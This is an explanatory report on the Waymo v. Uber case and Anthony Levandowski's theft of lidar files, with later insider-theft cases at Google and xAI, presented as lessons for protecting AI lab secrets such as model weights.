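# Waymo v. Uber and the Levandowski case as a precedent for insider theft at AI labs

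## How the files left Google and how the theft came to light, 2015 to early 2017

In December 2015, Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, then called Chauffeur, copied about 14,000 confidential files. Weeks later he left for a start-up that Uber went on to buy. Chauffeur became the company Waymo in December 2016, and Waymo sued Uber over the files two months later.

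People who worry about theft from AI labs cite the case because it involved an insider, someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, and AI labs have many insiders. In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, Toner (2026) listed insider threats among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American AI secrets. Labs mainly risk losing model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. These insights are held in code, in documents and in people's heads.

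### Trade secrets and lidar

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. "No government agency issues a trade secret," said William Alsup, the federal judge in the civil case, according to Verdict. An owner who takes no care to protect a secret can lose the legal right to protection, so the two sides fought over Google's own security.

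One of the two legal routes against a thief is for the owner to sue for misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using another's trade secret without permission. Waymo sued under a California statute and a federal one, and Alsup set out their nearly identical definitions in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff’s Motion* (2017). A company can be liable even if it only had reason to know that a secret reached it through theft or a breach of confidence. Reverse engineering and independent development are lawful.

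The other route is prosecution under 18 U.S.C. 1832, where state of mind matters more. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019), Levandowski intended to use the secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than Google and knew that this would injure Google. Unauthorised copying is enough for the crime, even if nobody uses the copy. Prosecutors charged 33 counts, each carrying up to ten years in prison, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one.

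Most of the secrets concerned lidar, a sensor mounted on the outside of the car. It fires pulses from an array of lasers and uses the reflections to work out the size, shape and distance of surrounding objects. Self-driving companies use lidar to map an area in advance and then to detect what is happening around the car as it drives. Google had designed its own lidar, with thousands of hardware and software components, while much of the industry still relied on units that anyone could buy.

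### The download

This account relies mostly on Alsup's order of May 2017 and the indictment of August 2019. Alsup was deciding whether to restrain Uber before trial, so his order records what he thought Waymo was likely to prove, and the indictment is a list of allegations. But the two accounts match on nearly everything important, and Uber did not deny in 2017 that Levandowski took the files.

In the summer of 2015 Levandowski told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that it would be nice to start a new self-driving car company, and that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's lidar. On 3 December he searched Google's intranet for "chauffeur svn login" and "chauffeur svn eee setup". SVN was the server where the hardware engineers kept their circuit-board drawings and schematics, and the searches suggest that he did not normally use it.

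On 11 December Levandowski installed TortoiseSVN, the specialised program that the server required, on his work laptop. He then downloaded over 14,000 files totalling 9.7 GB, including 2 GB from the lidar directories. On 14 December he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he reformatted the laptop with a new operating system, which wiped it.

On 4 and 11 January 2016, Levandowski exported six more documents from the company's Google Drive to a personal device. On 5 January he told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Google's lidar at his new company. He formed that company, Ottomotto, on 15 January and resigned from Google without notice on 27 January.

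The indictment differs from Alsup's account on the number of Drive files and on where the SVN files went. Prosecutors alleged at least 20 Drive files, while Alsup cited six. Part of the gap is due to the period covered, since the US Department of Justice counted from October 2015, and two of the seven Drive files it charged date from November and December. The grand jury also sat more than two years later, when much more evidence existed. For the SVN files, Alsup described a storage device plugged into the work laptop, while prosecutors said that Levandowski transferred the files to his personal laptop.

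These appear to be parts of the same event. According to *Hearing offers peek at what Uber stands to lose in Waymo trial* (Kendall, 2017), Waymo's lawyers told a hearing in September 2017 that the device was a card reader and that all but seven of the 14,000 files had been on Levandowski's personal computer. They said he deleted those files from the computer the same day.

Deleting the files did not remove every copy. Andy Crain, a forensic expert who testified for Waymo, told the jury that Levandowski had packed the files into a single bundle and made two further copies, one on a Drobo (a box that holds several hard drives) and one on an unidentified device. The Los Angeles Times' *Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say* reports that Crain also described other drives being connected to the laptop until early February 2016. One was named NEWCO, the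 code name for the Uber deal. Crain never had that drive and could not say what was on it.

### Why Google's controls did not stop it

Engineers had to email an administrator for a username and password to the server. Google encrypted traffic to and from the server and checked it against a list of authorised users, which it audited regularly. Levandowski had also signed confidentiality agreements in 2007, 2009 and 2012. Alsup thought this was strong evidence that Google had made reasonable efforts to keep its files secret, and Uber did not dispute the point at that stage.

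These measures controlled who had access, and Levandowski had it because he ran the lidar engineering team. They did not limit how much he took or what he did with the copy once it was on his laptop.

Copying the whole server did not look odd either. At the 2018 trial, Uber's lawyer Arturo Gonzalez questioned Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who designed the server, and pointed out that the entire repository downloaded to an employee's computer at login. According to Courthouse News, Zbrozek agreed that he did not know whether anyone monitored logins or "checkouts", meaning copies of the repository made to an engineer's own machine, and added that "nobody monitors when you get water from the fridge either". This is a little weaker than testimony that Google had no monitoring at all, but Zbrozek was the person best placed to know.

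Zbrozek had been blunter in 2016, when Google's lawyers first asked about the download. In emails that Gizmodo published in part, the engineer called the files "low-value" and wrote that the team had considered hosting them outside Google's systems. Zbrozek wrote that the value was in the software, that hardware had been "a second class citizen", and that a high-level manager looking at the designs once was no cause for alarm. In another message, Zbrozek complained that everyone did full checkouts and that it was uncomfortable to have lawyers treat them as suspicious.

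Uber emphasized Zbrozek's 2016 emails. Waymo replied that they gave first impressions, from before it knew that Levandowski had tried to hide the download. Zbrozek retreated on the stand, saying that the server held "all the electronics we need for a self-driving car". Uber's side countered that a Waymo lawyer had told him, the day before Waymo sued, that Google wanted everything on the server described as confidential. The emails seem to be better evidence than his testimony of how engineers thought about the files at the time, but they are poor evidence of what Levandowski was doing, because Zbrozek did not yet have the relevant facts.

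In September 2017, Gonzalez offered the "innocent explanation" that Levandowski had set off an automatic download by logging in. Alsup was unimpressed, saying, "He's the head guy, and suddenly he becomes a dumbo". The explanation accounts well for the number of files but doesn't explain the card reader or the wiped laptop at all.

Google's network logs held enough for Gary Brown, one of its forensic security engineers, to reconstruct the download long afterwards, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech* (2017). It seems that nobody looked at those logs while Levandowski still worked at Google. In an interview for *How Solid IP Security Policy Could Have Prevented The Waymo vs. Uber* (Gain, 2017), the analyst Clive Longbottom said that the company had lacked the ability to monitor and track what its employees accessed,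 which goes too far given what the logs recorded.

An alarm based only on download volume would not have helped much either, because every routine checkout would have set it off. The sequence of events was unusual. A manager who did not regularly use the server copied all of it, attached a storage device for a working day, wiped the laptop and resigned, all within seven weeks.

### How the theft came to light

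Google may have had a reason to watch Levandowski two years before the download. In 2012 he helped to form a lidar company, Odin Wave, without telling Google, according to the indictment. At a deposition in April 2017, Waymo's lawyers put it to him that a supplier had called Google in 2013 because Odin Wave had ordered something similar to Google's own parts. A lawyer's question is not evidence that the call took place. Levandowski invoked the right against self-incrimination more than 400 times at the deposition, which Harris covered in *Waymo vs. Uber*.

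Many colleagues also knew that Levandowski planned to leave. He discussed the start-up one to one with over 20 Google employees, by his own account in Stroz Friedberg's *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016), the forensic report that Uber commissioned before buying his company. He also held two larger meetings at his house, in about December 2015 and January 2016. The group discussed how to leave Google at the second meeting.

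Staff departures finally prompted an investigation. In July 2016 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, emailed the head of human resources to say that two more people were going to Otto, Levandowski's trucking business, and that the company needed a plan. The two who left late that month, Sameer Kshirsagar and Radu Raduta, had between them exported eight documents from Google Drive in June and July. Kshirsagar later swore that his exports were for work and that he kept no copies. By September an outside lawyer for Google was asking staff to help review the departed employees' account activity, and around October Brown found the downloads.

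Uber described a different motive, saying that executives afraid of losing engineers were looking for something to use against Levandowski when they found the downloads. But both sides said the departures came before the discovery.

On 13 December 2016 an employee of Gorilla Circuits, which made lidar components for Waymo, mistakenly sent a Waymo employee an email with the subject line "OTTO FILES". Attached to it were drawings of a circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. *A Stray Email Caused Google's Waymo to Sue Uber and Otto* (Korosec, 2017) attributes the lawsuit to this email in its headline. The email suggested that Uber might be using Waymo's designs, which is much harder to show than the theft itself. Brown had already found the theft about two months earlier. In February 2017 Waymo also obtained a filing in which Otto had told Nevada regulators about a custom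 lidar with 64 lasers, built in-house, and it sued on 23 February.

Counting from the download on 11 December 2015, the delays were as follows.

| Event | Date | Time since the download |
|---|---|---|
| Levandowski resigns | 27 January 2016 | 47 days |
| Google investigates the departures | Summer 2016 | Six to nine months |
| Brown finds the downloads | About October 2016 | About ten months |
| The supplier's email goes astray | 13 December 2016 | 368 days |
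| Waymo sues | 23 February 2017 | 440 days |

The forensic work took at most a few of the ten months. No one thought to check until the rest had passed, and by then Uber had owned Otto since August and had put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving cars.

### What Uber knew before it bought Otto

Levandowski told Stroz Friedberg's investigators that he began meeting Uber executives in June 2015, while still at Google. They first discussed Uber buying kits that would make ordinary cars self-driving. By December they were discussing Uber buying his company. In mid-January 2016, two weeks before he resigned, Uber executives were emailing each other about a document titled "NewCo Milestones v5" that they had prepared for him to review.

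Uber's internal emails referred to a joint defence agreement by 29 January, two days after the resignation. Such an agreement lets parties with separate lawyers share confidential legal advice while they prepare for a common opponent. The parties signed a written version on 11 April. In the District Court's order, Alsup inferred that Uber was examining Levandowski to prepare a defence against a suit from Waymo. Expecting a lawsuit makes it difficult to believe that Uber had not thought about Google's files, but it does not prove guilt, since hiring a rival's star engineer risks one anyway.

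Uber and Ottomotto's lawyers hired Stroz Friedberg in March 2016 to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept confidential material from Google. The firm copied 53 devices and online accounts and interviewed all five. Levandowski told the investigators that he had found five discs of Google data in a Drobo storage device in his closet. The discs held source code, design files, laser files and engineering documents for the self-driving cars.

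Levandowski had raised the discs with Uber at a meeting on 11 March. By his account, one executive, Cameron Poetzscher, told him to preserve them, while the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". He said he then took the discs to a shredding firm in Oakland, paid cash and got no receipt. Stroz Friedberg's investigators could not confirm this. Nobody at the shredding firm recognised his picture. A manager found a cash receipt for five discs, but it was dated 14 March and the signature was illegible.

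There was more in the report that should have worried a buyer:

- Levandowski's personal laptop held about 50,000 Google work emails, and the investigators found it "difficult to believe" that he had not known how much he had kept.
- On 14 December 2015 about 24,000 files in a folder named "chauffeur-svn" went from his desktop to the Trash. (Stroz's timeline counts folders as well as files, which may be why the figure exceeds 14,000.)
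- He had last opened one of Google's internal planning documents on 24 February 2016, four weeks after leaving.
- In March 2016 he sent a text about deleting iMessages every night, and told Lior Ron, Otto's co-founder, to delete all their messages. He tried to empty his laptop's Trash during the interview itself.

A report dated 5 August 2016 contained evidence of the SVN download about two months before Google found it. The investigators wrote that many of the deletions could have been good-faith attempts to get rid of material Levandowski had no right to keep, and they found no evidence that he had passed any of it to Ottomotto.

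That last finding is weaker than it sounds because Melanie Maugeri, who had managed digital forensics at Stroz Friedberg, testified that she examined only the equipment Levandowski handed over. She also testified that she was not instructed to investigate transfers to external drives and would not have had time to. The report, however, describes matching drives by serial number to the laptops' connection records, which seems to conflict with her testimony. Whichever account is right, the NEWCO drive was missing.

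Some published figures overstate the case against Levandowski. Of the 176,000 source code files that investigators found, his colleague Soren Juelsgaard had 174,311 and Levandowski had about 734. The investigators could not tell whether any of the code was Google's. The trade publication ClearanceJobs (2019) listed all 176,000 files among the findings against Levandowski, and Gizmodo's *The Due Diligence Report on Otto and Anthony Levandowski Is Finally Public* relayed a statement by Waymo that they came from his devices.

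It is less clear how many people at Uber knew of the findings. The company's outside lawyers asked for the interview memoranda in April 2016, before Uber signed the purchase agreement, and received redacted versions. Only lawyers were allowed to read the final report. Kalanick apparently never read it, according to Fortune (2018), and Bill Gurley, a director who voted for the deal, testified that he had heard it had "come back clean". Courthouse News' *Uber Says It Knew About Theft of Waymo Secrets* reported that, after Waymo won access to the report in court, Uber's lawyers acknowledged that people at the company had seen it and that Uber had known Levandowski took proprietary information.

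Uber said it never asked for the files and never had them. In a June 2017 court filing described in Reuters' *Uber Says It Never Told Levandowski to Take Waymo’s Files* (2017), the company said Kalanick had "emphatically" told Levandowski that Uber did not want any such information. Uber suggested that Levandowski had taken the files to secure a $120 million bonus he expected from Google, but did not explain how they would have helped. In a later statement carried by Axios' *The due diligence report at center of Waymo-Uber case*, Uber said 60 hours of inspections had found no Google material on its premises or computers.

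Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer Alsup's objection that Levandowski could consult the files on his own devices whenever he liked, without putting any of them on an Uber server, and that such use "might be virtually untraceable". Uber's offer letter to Kshirsagar forbade bringing in a former employer's confidential information. Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski and could find no document showing any policy that kept him away from its lidar designs.

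## The lawsuit, the settlement, the conviction and the pardon, from 2017

When Waymo sued in February 2017, it had strong evidence that Levandowski took the files and much weaker evidence that Uber used them. Uber maintained that it never received the files, so Waymo had to find its trade secrets in Uber's lidar. Waymo had made little progress when the case settled a year later.

### The order of May 2017

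Waymo asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a defendant until trial, and listed 121 items as trade secrets. In his order of 11 May, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Waymo had "compelling" evidence that Levandowski had taken its files. He also found that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had them. But some of the 121 items were not secrets, and Waymo had traced few of the 121 to Uber's technology.

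Part of the trouble was that Waymo tended to claim whole families of solutions to an engineering problem as its secrets, when its engineers had picked one. The first item on its list covered the spacing of light sources on a lidar circuit board. Alsup explained how lenses work and concluded that the supposed secret was "Optics 101". Waymo also revised its descriptions of the secrets as evidence came in, which he called "gamesmanship".

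Waymo's patent claims did worse. Its expert, Gregory Kintz, predicted under oath from the supplier's misdirected drawings and Otto's Nevada filing that Uber's lidar would send and receive its beams through a single shared lens. Uber's design at the time, Fuji, did not have one. Waymo then pointed to an older Uber design, Spider, but Uber had abandoned it in October 2016 without building a working prototype.

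Two similarities between Fuji and Waymo's own lidar impressed Alsup. Both used the same exact specification for placing laser diodes on a circuit board, which Waymo said it had reached through months of trial and error. An Uber engineer testified that the choice had not mattered much and "was easy to type", but Alsup didn't believe him. They also arranged the boards and diodes the same way, and Uber could not point to any other lidar that did. Alsup thought at least some information from the files had probably "seeped" into Uber's work. He held that this raised "serious questions" about whether Uber had used the information, which is a lower standard than showing that Waymo would probably win.

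Waymo wanted the judge to fill the remaining gaps with adverse inferences, assuming that the withheld evidence was bad for Uber. He refused. In April he had offered to delay the hearing by two months so that Waymo could gather perhaps 25 per cent more evidence, but Waymo had insisted on going ahead. Waymo could also return with better proof at any time before trial.

The injunction left Uber free to keep developing Fuji, including the two features that matched. Uber had to:

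- keep Levandowski off lidar work and out of any conversation about lidar with its staff or suppliers;
- use all its authority over him to get the files back to Waymo by 31 May;
- account under oath, by 23 June, for everyone who had seen or heard any part of them;
- log every communication in which he had mentioned lidar to anyone at Uber;
- let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect all of its lidar work.

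Alsup thought a ban on the matching features would hurt Uber's programme out of proportion to what Waymo had shown, and he held Waymo's overreaching against it. Barring Levandowski from lidar work did Uber very little harm, since he had stepped back from it the day before Uber filed its last brief. The bar still helped Waymo, because Alsup expected that if secrets did get mixed into Uber's designs, picking them out after a trial would be "a bone-crushing endeavor".

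### Why better proof of use never came

Levandowski was the obvious person to ask whether Uber had used Waymo's trade secrets, but he had been invoking his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination since March. Waymo had sued the companies but not Levandowski, which made it harder to use his silence against them. Alsup planned to tell jurors that they could assume Levandowski's answers would have hurt him, and to let them decide whether that counted against Uber.

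Levandowski also refused to hand over two personal laptops that he had used for Uber work. Uber later cited this refusal as a reason for firing him. His own lawyers searched the laptops at the request of Uber's lawyers and found none of Google's files, but they gave no details of how they had searched.

The Stroz report was the next best source, and the fight over it lasted until September 2017. Uber argued that the report was confidential legal advice. Jacqueline Corley, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence, disagreed, and Alsup upheld her in the District Court's *Order Denying Motions for Relief from Judge Corley's Nondispositive Pretrial Order*. Attorney-client privilege protects what clients tell their own lawyers to get legal advice. The law firms that used the Stroz investigation represented Uber and Ottomotto, not Levandowski, so the privilege did not cover what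 he told the investigators. The joint defence agreement did not change this, because such an agreement can preserve an existing privilege when allies share material but cannot create one.

A separate rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but the party can lose that protection by showing the documents to an adversary. Corley found that Uber had lost it this way, because Levandowski and Ottomotto were still Uber's counterparties in the purchase when they saw the report.

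Levandowski lost his appeal on 13 September, four weeks before the trial was due to start. On 28 September Uber disclosed that it had just "discovered" about 15,000 more emails and 85 GB of other documents from his time at Ottomotto. Alsup postponed the trial to December.

On 22 November, federal prosecutors wrote to Alsup about Richard Jacobs, a former Uber employee whom they had interviewed in a criminal investigation. Jacobs's lawyer had sent Uber a 37-page letter in May that accused the company of destroying evidence, hacking and corporate espionage. Uber had never produced the letter in the civil case. Alsup postponed the trial again, to 5 February 2018, and later agreed with a court-appointed official that Uber should have produced the letter.

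Days before the trial, Alsup described the permanently lost evidence in the District Court's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018). It included hundreds of text messages between Levandowski, Ron, Kalanick and a fourth person at Uber, and five discs that Levandowski said he had shredded. Uber executives had known about the discs since March 2016, but the company did not tell Waymo until June 2017, which broke a court order. Uber had also used ephemeral messaging, in which messages delete themselves.

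To protect the Stroz report, Uber had insisted that it expected a suit from Waymo when it began the Otto purchase. But once Waymo accused it of failing to keep evidence, Uber said that it had not reasonably foreseen a suit. Alsup called this "a performance deserving of an Academy Award". The draft terms for buying Otto had even covered who would pay if Waymo brought "super duper litigation". Alsup ruled that Uber had a duty to keep evidence from January 2016, but he put off deciding whether it had destroyed any on purpose until he had heard Waymo's case at trial. The parties settled before he could decide.

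The judge was losing patience with Waymo as well. He wrote that it had complained about Uber's conduct so often that he saw a "troubling possibility" that it could not prove its case on the merits. He planned to let Waymo cite the disappearing messages to explain why it had so little evidence, and to let Uber reply that Waymo used such messages too. The missing texts were consistent with both a cover-up and Uber's account that there was little to find. A jury might have chosen one of these explanations, but it would have had the same incomplete evidence.

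### The settlement

Only eight of the claimed secrets remained at trial. One was a "negative" secret, meaning knowledge of which technical approaches do not work. Courthouse News reported that Waymo said it had spent $50 million learning this. The public never learned much about the eight, because reporters had to leave the courtroom whenever the details came up. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Knowledge at Wharton that it was unclear whether the eight qualified as trade secrets.

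On 9 February 2018, the trial's fifth day, the two companies settled. Axios' *Stunner* (2018) reported that Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, worth about $244.8 million. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a value for the whole of Uber:

$244.8 million ÷ 0.0034 = $72 billion

The $245 million valuation of the stake used the share price from one of Uber's funding rounds. The Japanese investor SoftBank had recently bought Uber shares from insiders for much less, so the stake was probably worth well under $245 million at the time.

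Uber also promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (2018) pointed out that Waymo had sued only over hardware, so the promise on software went beyond its lawsuit. But Waymo got less than it had demanded in 2017, when, according to Carrier Management (2018), it asked for at least $1 billion, an independent monitor and an apology.

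The strength of Waymo's case is hard to judge from the size of the settlement. Axios thought the sum looked small for companies of this size, perhaps because Waymo's lawyers had not shown economic harm. But *Waymo and Uber reach settlement in trade secret case* cites Elizabeth Rowe, a University of Florida law professor who had studied about 150 trade secret verdicts, as saying that $245 million would have ranked second among them. Both sides also had other reasons to settle. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already owned part of Uber, and Alphabet's chief executive, Larry Page, might have had to testify the following week.

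No jury ruled on whether Uber used Waymo's secrets. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expressed regret over the Otto purchase in *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (2018) but said he did not believe any secrets had reached Uber. Kalanick, whom investors had forced out in 2017, said Uber would have won.

The settlement also left open where an engineer's general know-how ends and a former employer's trade secrets begin. California bans non-compete agreements, so an employer there cannot stop an engineer from joining a rival without showing that the engineer has misused trade secrets or threatens to. Goldman doubted that Waymo would have sued if Levandowski had taken only "his brain with him". A court can separate know-how from secrets in files, but he saw no good way to do this for what an engineer remembers. A verdict on the negative secret might have shown where a jury would draw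 the line.

### The conviction

The criminal case began on the same day as the injunction, when Alsup sent the evidence to federal prosecutors in a one-page *Order of Referral to United States Attorney* (2017). He took no position on whether they should bring charges. A grand jury indicted Levandowski 27 months later, on 15 August 2019, on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft. "Theft is not innovation," said David Anderson, the US Attorney for the Northern District of California, in his office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019).

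Prosecutors had an easier job than Waymo, because they did not have to find anything in Uber's lidar.

In March 2020 Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to one count, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 32. The count concerned a Google Drive document called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", which tracked the self-driving project's status and was not a lidar design. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*), he admitted that the document was a trade secret, that he took it to benefit himself and Uber, and that he opened it after resigning. He also admitted downloading the 14,000 server files and moving them to his personal laptop, but he did not plead guilty to stealing them.

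Levandowski accepted that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. The stake Uber gave Waymo in the settlement was nominally worth over 160 times as much. The loss figure is a value agreed for sentencing on one document, while the stake is what Uber paid to end a lawsuit over its whole lidar programme, so neither is an estimate of what the 14,000 files were worth.

The agreed value of the document helped set the recommended sentence, which the law firm Troutman (2020) put at 24 to 30 months. Prosecutors asked for 27 months, according to Gizmodo. The defence wanted a year of home confinement. On 4 August 2020 Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison and three years of supervised release. The sentence also included a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution to Waymo, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern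 District of California).

Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". His main reason for prison was deterrence. According to Courthouse News, he thought home confinement would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer", because most people in Levandowski's position would risk it for a chance at billions. He also ordered Levandowski to give talks titled "Why I Went to Federal Prison".

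Levandowski's lawyers repeated at the hearing that nobody had shown that Uber or Ottomotto used the secrets. Alsup partly agreed, saying it was "probably true" that Uber's design was going to be different and that much of the material turned out not to be very relevant. But he said a competitor would still have found some of it useful, and compared it to a football coach getting the other team's game plan. In 2017, he had suspected that Waymo's designs had seeped into Fuji. His later view probably deserves more weight because he had seen far more evidence by 2020, although he was sentencing Levandowski over a status document and did not have to decide what was in Uber's lidar.

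### The pardon and the bankruptcy

Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, Alsup let Levandowski stay out of prison until it was safe to go in, even if that took a year. President Trump granted him a full pardon on 20 January 2021, before he had started serving his sentence.

The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) justified the pardon by saying that Levandowski had "paid a significant price" and planned to use his talents for the public good. It named 13 supporters, including the investor Peter Thiel, Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, and the former Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz. It also quoted Alsup's remark that Levandowski was a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs", which is misleading because Alsup said this at the hearing where he insisted on prison. The statement's description of the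 crime as "a single criminal count arising from civil litigation" is also misleading, because the crime was the theft, and the civil case brought the evidence of it to prosecutors.

A pardon does not cancel private debts, and Levandowski owed Google $179 million. Arbitrators had awarded Google that sum in a separate private case for breach of contract, partly because he had lured away its engineers. Courts upheld the award, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, the month of his plea agreement. Google may have collected less than the full amount, since creditors of a bankrupt person often recover only part of their claims. The award was still his largest penalty, over 200 times his fine and restitution combined, and much of the dispute behind it was about recruiting colleagues.

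### Atoms and the two readings of deterrence

Levandowski now works for Kalanick again. In March 2026 Atoms, Kalanick's industrial robotics company, bought Pronto, Levandowski's start-up, which automates vehicles for mining and heavy industry. In July Atoms raised $1.7 billion in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Kalanick raises $1.7B for Atoms, and Uber invests too* (Dina, 2026) lists Uber among the investors.

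In September the Financial Times reported that Uber's share was $100 million, that Levandowski was leading work on robotaxi technology at Atoms, and that the two companies had held early talks about using it on Uber's network. Popa (2026), in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*, reported both this and Atoms's denial. Atoms called itself "an industrial software company" with "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market", but added that Uber might use its technology for ride-hailing. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the robotaxi plans are uncertain, though Levandowski's job and Uber's investment are better established.

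On one reading, stealing from Google was ruinous. Levandowski spent more than three years under civil and criminal investigation, lost his job at Uber, became a convicted felon and went bankrupt. He told Alsup that he felt "a great deal of shame and guilt". The Financial Times put Uber's litigation costs at close to $350 million and said that the affair contributed to Kalanick's removal.

The other reading applies Alsup's own test, which was what the next engineer tempted to steal trade secrets would learn from the sentence. Alsup thought a year of home confinement was too weak a warning, and Levandowski did not serve even that. He is back in the industry, working for Kalanick again, and Uber, which paid for his last move, is a shareholder. Kalanick doesn't seem chastened either. *Travis Kalanick is back* (Roberts, 2026) reports that he still defends all his choices as Uber's chief executive.

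The first reading seems right about money and the second about prison. The financial damage was severe, but a very rich employer needed years of litigation to inflict it. A thief who expects to leave the country or to have nothing worth seizing would have less to fear from a civil award. The pardon is a poor guide for most engineers, because few have a supporter as influential as Peter Thiel, who vouched for Levandowski. It may mean more to prominent founders with powerful friends, the people Alsup most wanted to deter.

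## Insider theft cases at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Four cases since 2024 concern insiders at AI companies. Two are criminal prosecutions of engineers at Google and OpenAI. In the other two, xAI and Apple each sued OpenAI over what their former employees allegedly took. So far only the Google prosecution has gone to a jury.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, sent more than 1,000 Google files to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google's supercomputers use to train and run AI models. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he took over 2,000 pages. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan.

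The Justice Department announced Ding's arrest and indictment in March 2024. According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's source files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. They also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023, while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work.

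Google caught one upload quickly. In early December 2023 it noticed that Ding had sent files to a second personal account, and an investigator questioned him. According to the indictment, Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material he held. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the main set of uploads, which had begun about 19 months earlier.

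In Levandowski's case, the equivalent delay was about ten months. In both cases Google already had the logs and read them once it learned of the engineer's outside plans. The signed statement was also of little use. China Money Network reports that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after he signed the statement.

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jurors deliberated for three hours. Prosecutors had treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, argued that none of them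 qualified and that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", though the crime does not require use.

Trade secret theft and economic espionage cover the same acts but differ in who is supposed to benefit. In a theft case, the beneficiary can be anyone other than the secret's owner. For economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body acting for one, would benefit, and benefit to a foreign company alone is not enough. Espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, and theft up to 10.

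Ding's espionage convictions failed on this point when Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on all seven espionage counts on 20 August, but the judge let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage in which Chhabria wrote that there was no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Prosecutors had relied on presentations in which Ding cited China's AI policies, and on his application to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government. But he applied in late 2023, months after the main uploads ended. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

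On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ, with Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, giving $2,500 and Business Today (2026) giving $25,000. Ding's sentence is light for a conviction at trial on seven counts, given that Levandowski got 18 months after pleading guilty to a single count over a status document.

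Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government also sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus, barring Americans from investing in any of them. The sanctions do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the government can impose them on businesses that an American criminal court would struggle to punish.

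### xAI against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, copied confidential files to a personal system in July and resigned days later. xAI said that he had renamed files and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide the copying. The company also said that it discovered the copying within about three weeks by reviewing its security logs, and that Li then admitted in writing that he had taken files.

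If those allegations are accurate, xAI discovered the copying much faster than Google did in either of its cases, and it had a confession, which Waymo never got. xAI still could not use this evidence to build a case against OpenAI.

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached several of its employees to get source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but gave xAI until 17 March to try again. As Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) explains, Lin thought the allegations might point to theft by former employees, but they did not describe any wrongdoing by OpenAI.

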